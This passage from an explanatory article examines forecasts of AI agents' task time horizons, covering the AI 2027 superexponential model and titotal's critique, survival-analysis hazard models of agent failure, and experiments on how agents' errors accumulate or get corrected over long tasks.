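| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 25 | 38 |
| 15 milliseconds | 25.3 | 37 | 101 |

An agent that starts at 15 milliseconds instead of 4 hours has a horizon almost a million times shorter, yet on the superexponential curve it reaches a work-month only 20 months later, compared with about 80 months later on the exponential curve. The superexponential curve therefore puts an agent with a 15-millisecond horizon three years away from doing a month's work, which is implausible. This happens because the curve fits every possible doubling into 40 months, whatever the starting horizon.

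If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in AI 2027, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, and the horizon would become infinite around the beginning of 2029, not counting any speed-up from AI doing research. The superexponential curve reaches Jurkovic's 1.5-month threshold in 29 months, against 45 months at a constant doubling time, and Lifland's ten-year threshold in 37 months, against 73. Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times Jurkovic's, but the superexponential curve reaches it only eight months later. Using the top of Lifland's range for the required horizon, 1,200 years, instead of ten years adds about four months on the superexponential curve and 31 on the exponential one.

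The result is much more sensitive to how fast doubling times shrink. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, Lifland's threshold would be 51 months away, and at 15% it would be 28 months away. The April forecast used ranges for most of its inputs but exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model and its code, only about 300 lines long, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal thought the model was poorly justified, fit past data badly and did not always match its own description.

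The objection to the curve's form starts from the rule written as an equation. With the forecast's middle estimates, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

The denominator reaches zero in month 45, and the formula has no meaning after that. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part. This alone doesn't refute the model, because the simulation uses the curve only until a superhuman coder arrives, and the curve could be a good approximation until then. But titotal argued that such an unusual curve needs strong evidence. Infinitely many curves are superexponential, and most arguments for such growth do not single out this one.

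A Reddit user had already tested how much the starting point matters by changing it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also includes exponential runs, which do depend on the starting point.

titotal went on to dispute the reasons for the 10% rule. One of them was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. GPT-4 reportedly waited seven months after its main training and xAI's Grok 3 only about one, and the forecasters thought that taking this into account would make the trend look more superexponential. But if the older models were finished long before their release, progress between finished models was slower than progress between releases, so the argument points the other way. The forecasters later agreed that it was mistaken.

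AI 2027 also based its superexponential curve on the 3.5-month doubling time since 2024. As titotal noted, a single speedup could equally be a move to a faster exponential, or the one-time gain from agency training that METR had described. Doubling times would have to keep shrinking to support the 10% rule.

The critic also doubted that long tasks need few new skills. An amateur can often do a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job usually takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short jobs than of long ones. This doubt is reasonable, though neither side had measurements of how hard successive doublings of the time horizon are. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the forecast's remaining argument, that a superhuman system should have an infinite horizon, only in a footnote and did not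 fully endorse it.

### Running the model backwards

If the model describes how AI progress works, it should also describe the recent past. To test this, titotal ran it backwards from 2025 with Jurkovic's middle estimates. The superexponential curve, including the speed-up from AI research, did not match METR's earlier measurements at all. The curve labelled exponential came closer but also did not fit well.

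The model's speed-up factor for research was also about 0.6 in 2022, which implied that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The code set the factor to about 1.1 at the start of the simulation but did not stop it from falling below 1 for earlier dates.

A curve that fits past data well may still be a poor guide to the future. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the AI 2027 form without the research speed-up, in which each doubling takes about 8% less time than the one before. The second, which titotal called "quadexp", is an exponential whose exponent is quadratic in time. Its doubling times also shrink, but the horizon is finite at every date. The two curves fit the data about equally well, yet by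 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first and a few months on the second. Evidence that growth is faster than exponential would therefore not be evidence that the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving plausible reasons for ignoring some of the data. The critic endorsed none of them. The dates in the table are when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

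| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at a 10-hour horizon | Never | Never |

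### Where the text and the code differed

Some of the critique concerned how the forecasters presented the model. The AI 2027 site showed METR's data with a rising curve and a note that each doubling gets 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the simulation and was only meant to give a rough idea of it. His AI 2027 colleagues Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo had posted new METR results on versions of this graph as support for the forecast, although Kokotajlo said it was far too early to call.

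For the second method, the write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that agents would match the best humans in 2026. Instead of that fit, the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland said that the fit had informed these ranges. titotal at first wrote that the write-up left out the ranges, then corrected this, but maintained that a reader would have thought the fit went into the model.

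### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in a comment soon after the critique, and they and their colleagues published a longer reply late in 2025. They paid titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic, $500 each under a programme that rewarded finding errors.

The most important error was in the research speed-up. Lifland had meant the simulation to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway between a factor of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error also produced factors below 1 for past dates, which the intended version can't do. Fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

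The fix also improved the superexponential curve's fit to past horizons, while the exponential curve's fit to the earliest measurements got worse. The forecasters said the superexponential curve's fit was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it. They also warned against relying on such tests, since METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks of different kinds.

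After the forecasters made all the corrections prompted by the two critics and a few small ones of their own, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the trend-extension method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Little of this 27-month delay came from the dispute about the curve. Lifland had already updated the model in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson. The largest change in that update, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, added about 13 months. Together with the later bug fix, it accounts for about 22 of the 27 months. Changing when superexponential growth begins added about five months. Only a quarter of runs now began with it, and the rest, apart from the 10% with slower growth, switched to it at some longer horizon. Replacing the fixed 10% shrinkage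 rate with a range of values added about a month.

titotal found the new version stranger than the old one. If growth is still exponential today and speeds up later, the recent acceleration in METR's data can't be a reason for the curve, and only the claim that long tasks need few new skills remains.

The forecasters accepted much of this point. They agreed that the recent acceleration was weak evidence and said they relied mainly on conceptual arguments. They admitted that their thinking about superexponential growth was underdeveloped when they published, but concluded that the 45% probability they had given it was too low. Their main reasons were the argument from planning skills and a stronger version of the claim that a sufficiently capable system must have an infinite horizon.

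They also responded to the test with absurdly short starting horizons. They argued that the doubling time should depend on how capable the agents are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In the earlier example, if a doubling takes 4 months at a horizon of 4 hours, applying the 10% rule backwards gives a doubling time of 32 months at 15 milliseconds. Reaching 4 hours from there would take almost 24 years, so the shorter start would substantially delay the forecast.

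This answers the test well, but the curve still reaches infinity after ten times the current doubling time, whatever the current horizon is. That takes 45 months with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and 70 months with METR's long-run figure of 7 months. The date therefore depends on the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks. METR's data constrain the doubling time only loosely, and the rate of shrinkage came mostly from intuition.

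Lifland estimated how hard doublings are at different lengths without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Compared with his estimates, the 10% rule sped up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He expected substantial acceleration to begin when horizons reached weeks or months. If he is right, the measurements available in 2025, which covered horizons of a few hours at most, could neither confirm nor refute that acceleration. The forecasters also wrote that the data were not strong evidence in either direction.

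In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They argued that this was unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. Their next model kept the same form of curve, with each doubling needing about 8% less progress than the last. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did, largely because it assumes AI speeds up research less before that point.

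## May 2025 onward: Whether an agent's failure rate stays constant through a task

The AI 2027 dispute was about how horizons grow from year to year. In May 2025, between the forecast and titotal's critique, Ord examined how a single agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This affects how much a lower per-step error rate lengthens the horizon, and it tests premise 3 of the argument, that the error rate is the same at every step.

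### Ord's half-life model

Ord used survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people, machines or atoms last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. His assumption that the risk is the same in every minute of human time means the hazard rate is constant.

If the hazard is e per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

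P(success) = exp(−e × t)

For small e, this is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. It is also the formula for radioactive decay, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

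The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every 7 months, an agent that completes 99% of day-long tasks should arrive about four years after one that completes half of them.

Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success level, so a failure rate that halves every 7 months would explain why Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for the 50% horizon (212 days) and the 80% horizon (213 days).

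Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's curve did and others worse, and he judged the two about equal overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable parameter and METR's curve has two, but he didn't run a formal comparison. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

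Human success rates did not fit the model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people fix their earlier mistakes. The data also combine people of different ability, which produces the same slow decline even if each person has a constant hazard. Ord pointed out in a footnote that a similar effect could arise with agents if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

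### The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

The ratio between the two horizons is the easiest prediction to check. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, METR measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered that close enough to 32%, given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the half-life model's predictions. Using TH1.0, its first set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 9%. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. It also predicts a 6% failure rate on 27-minute tasks, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

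One model's ratio is weak evidence because the confidence interval for that 50% horizon is so wide. The ratio also depends on the curve-fitting procedure. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits METR's public data with a somewhat different procedure. For Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, the refit gives a 50% horizon of only 132 minutes and a slope that implies a ratio of 25%. On TH1.1, it gives 294 minutes and 18%.

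Zhao lists slopes for 15 fits to leading models, five on TH1.0 and ten on TH1.1. They imply that a model's 80% horizon is between 10% and 29% of its 50% horizon, always below the 32% that a constant hazard would give. These agents therefore fail more often on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon than a constant hazard predicts.

### Hamilton's fits and Ord's retraction

Hamilton (2026) came to the question from medicine, where hazards are seldom constant. A newborn's risk of death is high, falls through childhood, and rises again in old age. In a blog post that January he refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. The chance of success is then

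P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts before failing, and the shape k describes how its hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has survived, so failures concentrate near the start. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on.

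Every agent had a shape below 1. Leading models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a shape of about 0.37. Hamilton concluded that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while agents keep failing at a higher background rate. Larger models had longer scales, but he found no relation between model size and shape. He warned that shape and scale are correlated and hard to estimate separately, especially for early models that failed at almost everything.

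Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026. He was persuaded because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. In his reading, the shapes cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed over the years, so nearly all the growth in horizons has come from the scale.

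Opus 4.5's results puzzled Ord. Its 80% horizon was ordinary but only 9% as long as its 50% horizon, a ratio that requires a Weibull shape of about 0.48. A shape that low, similar to a human's, would explain the gap. But Hamilton's shape estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other models, and the model resembled a person in its scale instead. Ord suspected that noise explained the mismatch.

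Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve each fitted better for seven models, with the log-logistic slightly better overall. The two curves are close between 20% and 80% success but differ where failures are rare. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic, and the data don't show which is right. Hamilton estimated that telling them apart where failures are very rare could take more than 10,000 tasks.

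### How the shape changes the growth of horizons

Suppose for now that the fitted shapes do describe what happens during a task. To see what that does to the argument about error, write the total risk an agent has accumulated after t minutes as e × t^k. Its chance of success is exp(−e × t^k). The 50% horizon H is the length at which this equals one half, so e × H^k = ln 2, and

H = (ln 2 / e)^(1/k)

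When k is 1, this is the earlier formula, and halving e doubles the horizon. In general, halving e multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k). The table gives the results for the shapes Hamilton reported.

| Shape k | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon after e halves | Horizon doubling time if e halves every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 32% | 2.0 times longer | 7 months |
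| 0.9 | 28% | 2.2 times longer | 6.3 months |
| 0.8 | 24% | 2.4 times longer | 5.6 months |
| 0.6 | 15% | 3.2 times longer | 4.2 months |
| 0.37 (people) | 5% | 6.5 times longer | 2.6 months |

A shape below 1 makes the horizon grow faster as e approaches zero, but it doesn't make growth superexponential in calendar time, because each halving of e still multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If e halves at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than at a shape of 1. A measured doubling time of 7 months and a shape of 0.8 would imply that e has been halving about every 9 months.

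Ord wrote in the web version of his 2025 paper that reducing the hazard by some factor at every moment lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the form of the curve. The formula also shows that this holds only if the hazard is constant. With a shape of 0.8, halving the hazard throughout makes every horizon 2.4 times longer.

Growth would become superexponential if the shape k kept falling. Suppose e starts at 1% and halves every 7 months. With k fixed at 0.8, the horizon starts at 200 minutes and each halving multiplies it by 2.4. If k instead falls from 0.8 to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 over three halvings, they multiply the horizon by 3.6, 4.3 and 5.4 in turn. Agents that became steadily better at recovering as they worked might follow such a path. But neither the comparison by model size nor the one over the years shows the shape falling, so Hamilton's results don't support this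 route to superexponential growth.

### How unequal tasks imitate a falling hazard

Hamilton and Ord both read the curve as a record of what happens during a task, but METR records only whether an agent succeeded at each task. The tasks that take people four hours are not longer versions of the ones that take them 30 minutes.

This is the problem in Ord's footnote, and a made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task.

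| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Prediction from a single constant hazard that matches at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1% |

Success on all tasks falls much more slowly than a single constant hazard predicts. By four hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so its remaining successes come from easy ones, on which its hazard was always low. Someone who saw only the all-tasks column would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard falls as it works.

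Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proved in November 2026 that this problem affects horizon curves in general. If β, the steepness of METR's curve, is 1 or less (equivalently, if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon), then a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly that curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. In Zhao's model, where tasks differ in difficulty and each follows a Weibull curve with the same shape k, the horizon curve rules out only values of k below β.

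The same holds for Weibull fits. A fitted shape of 0.6 means that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, but it could be 1 or 2. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of unequal difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to its successes. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models. More runs on more tasks would not resolve this ambiguity, because it remains even if the curve is known perfectly.

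### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. In the example above, suppose the agent attempts the same one-hour task twice. The chance that both runs succeed is 84% on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones, which averages to 45%. This equals the agent's chance of completing a two-hour task in a single run. The two chances are equal for any mixture of easy and hard tasks if the hazard is constant within each task, because two one-hour runs then carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

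Comparing an agent's chance of completing one two-hour task with its chance of completing two one-hour tasks shows whether its failure rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate falls, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new one, so it is more likely to complete the two-hour task. If the rate rises, it is more likely to complete both one-hour tasks.

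Zhao expresses this comparison in terms of task length. The two-success horizon, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time, is shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1/k). The factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls, and less than 2 if it rises. If an agent either always or never solved a given task, the factor would instead be 1, because a second run would add no information.

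METR's repeated runs allow this comparison. The table shows TH1.0 results for leading models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fits, and uses only pairs of runs that METR launched at different times.

| Model | Factor by which the two-success horizon is shorter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
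| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |

All five intervals lie below 2. Taken at face value, they imply that these agents' hazard rises with task length, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. Zhao's fits had already suggested this for o3 and GPT-5, because the steepness of their horizon curves was above 1.

The TH1.1 results are less clear. When Zhao uses every pair of runs, nine of ten leading models have intervals on the rising side. When the analysis excludes pairs launched together, only five models have enough runs from different times, and three of those have intervals on the rising side. When Zhao separates the tasks that METR timed people on from those with estimated times, no leading model's interval lies entirely on the rising side in either group.

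Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis choice in the two sets, Zhao found no interval that lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. The paper acknowledges that failing to detect a falling hazard isn't evidence against one.

Alfredo Merlet Echavarría reached similar figures with a different method in an October 2026 preprint that Zhao describes. He measured the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged across models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the 50% horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. He presented this as a gap between what agents can do and what they can be relied on to do. If the hazard were constant within each task, the length would be 4 times shorter.

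### What the rising hazard depends on

Zhao lists several assumptions behind these estimates that METR's data can't confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent. If a faulty server made several runs fail together, the agreement between them would look like a rising hazard. Using runs from different times reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a fault in the task itself or in METR's software could persist for weeks. Zhao's check for dependence between runs would usually miss a small effect, and for the leading TH1.0 models it couldn't rule out one large enough to overturn the result.

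The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that METR's curve has the right form. The paper calculates intervals for each model separately and doesn't correct for the number of intervals. But random errors in METR's human completion times would tend to hide a failure rate that rises during a task, so correcting for them might strengthen the finding. The paper is recent and has a single author. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that the author personally checked the proofs and results.

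The argument about horizons depends most on the assumption that a 30-minute task resembles the first 30 minutes of a longer one. If it does, a shape above 1 means that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. That could happen if one mistake makes the next more likely, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in agents' tool calls. If it doesn't, the same shape means only that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one. METR's data fit either interpretation. Distinguishing them would require repeated runs of the same task at each of several lengths, for example by stopping it at successive checkpoints.

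Whichever description is right, the factor in the table is also the factor by which the horizon grows when the hazard halves, because requiring two successes on a task has the same effect in Zhao's model as doubling its hazard. For Opus 4.5, halving the hazard would multiply the horizon by about 1.35, whereas a Weibull shape of 0.8 predicted a factor of 2.4. With the factor of 1.35, developers would have to halve the hazard about every 3 months to keep horizons doubling every 7 months. This assumes that each new agent reduces the hazard by the same proportion on every task.

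Horizons still grow exponentially in that case if the hazard halves at regular intervals. Pranay Mahendrakar argued in another preprint of October 2026, which Zhao also describes, that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is correct, while every forecast for high reliability depends on it.

### How often repeated runs agree

The simplest sign that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty is how often an agent's repeated runs agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result for 83% of the agent-task combinations in TH1.1. The figure would be about 60% if each run were an independent draw at the success rate that the fitted curve gives for a task of that length.

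The 60% is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. Near the horizon, unanimity should be rare if an agent's failures are random slips. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of a certain length, six runs of one task would all agree only 3% of the time. Even at a 90% chance, they would all agree only about half the time.

The agreement between runs fits better with the missing-skills account than with the idea that agents fail mainly through random slips. If e partly reflects missing skills, making an agent more careful would reduce only part of it.

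Nguyen and Fithian's figure could arise from independent runs if each agent's success rate varies by task, with some rates near 0% and others near 100%, so it doesn't show that one run influences another. Their model, which also estimates each task's difficulty, treats additional runs of a task as partly redundant and gives them less weight.

Runs outside METR's data show the same tendency, but to very different degrees. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as changing records across several office systems, that each model attempted 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and failed 106 every time, so it got the same result in all 20 attempts on 68% of the tasks. Its average success rate was 66.5%. If it had had that chance of success on every task, it would almost never have got the same result 20 times.

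The failures of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked more like random slips. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time, so its results were mixed on about three-quarters of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was in between, with 87% and 22%. Making fewer slips could greatly raise the success rate of a model like Kimi K3, which has already shown it can do nearly every task. Opus 5 has less to gain from fewer slips, because almost two-thirds of its failures are on tasks it never completed.

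The benchmark doesn't measure its tasks in human time, so nobody can use it to calculate a time horizon or how the failure rate changes through a task. Princeton researchers found that every model they examined had a large gap between what it can do at least once and what it does every time. They also found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

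## September 2025 onward: Whether agents' errors accumulate, get corrected or reach a floor

METR's data can't show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works. Zhao points out that experiments can test this directly by scoring every step or varying the length of a single task. Sinha and colleagues had already run such an experiment in September 2025, in the same paper as their formula for the horizon. They found that the error rate was not constant, although their formula assumes it is.

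### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure to carry out simple instructions.

The tests covered seven models that anyone can download, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. The models had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had to answer without reasoning in writing first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is inconsistent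 with a near-perfect first step.

The error rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes did not count against later turns. Larger models kept going for more turns, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, though four sizes in one model family and three in the other are too few to establish a trend.

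### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could decline because the text the model has to read gets longer, or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost nothing. Errors in the history reduced accuracy further, and more errors reduced it more. Larger models did not avoid this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict how a text continues will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

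The Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to favor the right answer over the most likely continuation. The system also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making them work out each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

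Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The number was 2,176 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for xAI's Grok 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was six at most for models that had to answer immediately, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 2,000.

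Steps of this kind probably aren't what limits GPT-5 on METR's tasks. GPT-5 added up 2,176 words with 80% reliability. A person taking five seconds per word would need about three hours to do that, which is longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on those tasks. Its failures on two-hour software tasks more likely involve deciding what to do.

Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. Their experiment can show that a model becomes less reliable as a run gets longer and can rule out bad planning as the cause. But it can't measure a horizon in hours, and it provides little evidence about work in which several plans are acceptable or mistakes are easy to undo.

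They also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed runs on more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates rely on judgements made by hand, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do the task.

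### Longer strings

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, November 2025) tested models on the same tasks at different lengths. The models, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. They could not use calculators or write code.

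Hou and colleagues tested whether accuracy declines exponentially with length, as a constant error rate predicts. They rejected this for all 19 curves, each of which covered one model on one version of a task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped faster than an exponential would. The length at which half the answers were fully correct ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

They describe the drop with the formula

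P(all N steps correct) = exp(−e × g^(N−1) × N)

Here e is the error rate on a one-step string, and g is the factor by which the average error per step grows with each added step. If g is 1, this is the constant-error formula. The fitted values of g lie between 1.003 and 1.10. Even a g slightly above 1 greatly changes how much a lower e lengthens the horizon, as the table shows for g = 1.02.

| Error rate e | 50% horizon if the error is constant, in steps | 50% horizon if g = 1.02, in steps |
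|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 99 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 184 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 279 |

The horizon still grows without limit as e approaches zero, but each halving of e adds at most 35 steps instead of doubling the horizon. If e halved every 7 months and g stayed constant, the horizon would grow roughly linearly.

That conclusion depends on one formula, but others also fit the data. Hou and colleagues tried three other curves, each with two adjustable numbers. The one that fitted best on 14 of the 19 data sets has the same form as the Weibull curve from the previous section, with a shape above 1. Under that curve, the horizon would still grow exponentially if e halved at a steady pace. Better models may also have a lower g. The experiment shows that errors on these tasks grow faster than in proportion to length, but not how the horizon would respond to much lower error rates.

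The experiment also doesn't establish the cause. Hou and colleagues infer that errors at different positions influence one another, but they scored only whole answers and leave the mechanism open. The models also solved ten problems in each reply, so longer strings meant much longer replies.

When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the operator strings into two parts, the length at which it got half the answers right rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. This supports the view that length itself raises the error rate, because splitting a string would gain nothing if the rate were constant. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often made errors when recombining the parts. Even when all the parts were correct, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two parts and 76% with three.

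### Different errors within one run

An error rate can also rise because later steps are harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored several parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag the code if it had appeared before.

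The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate on the additions and codes rose little, if at all. But the chance of a first error in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Recognising a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier did not get harder. The additional errors came from codes that last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the run, and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones. It made one such false alarm in about 3,900 new codes before step 200 and 39 in about 3,700 afterwards.

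Part of the rise therefore came from what the late steps required. An agent on a project that lasts weeks also has to refer back to more earlier decisions than one on an hour-long project, so its error rate may not stay constant even if its abilities don't deteriorate as it works. Larger versions of Qwen3 did better. After step 173, the 14-billion-parameter version made its first recognition errors at about one-eighth of the 8-billion version's rate, and the 32-billion version at about one twenty-eighth. Serval tested one family of small models on one artificial task, so the result is best read as an example of how errors can differ.

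### Undoing mistakes

None of this rules out long horizons, because an agent doesn't need perfect steps if it can repair its mistakes. Suppose it errs on 1% of steps but notices and undoes 90% of those errors in time. Only 0.1% of steps then contain a fatal error, and its 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. If c is the share of errors it undoes, the horizon is

H ≈ 0.693 / (e × (1 − c))

Raising the share of errors that get corrected (c) from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, as does halving the per-step error rate (e). If c approached 100%, the horizon could grow without limit even if e stayed at 1%.

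Error correction could also shorten doubling times. If the per-step error rate, e, halves every 7 months and the share of errors left uncorrected, 1 − c, halves every 14 months, the horizon doubles about every 4.7 months. Growth would still be exponential, and would be superexponential only while one of the halving times was shrinking, for example while developers were first teaching agents to check their work.

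Telling a model to check itself has worked poorly so far. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to recalculate the whole sum before each new turn. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the long checks made them run out of room for text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns from the context worked better because it left fewer of the model's own errors there. This is possible here only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

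Information from outside the model was more effective in Serval's experiments. At about step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own earlier lines to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it. When Serval put the last correct count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

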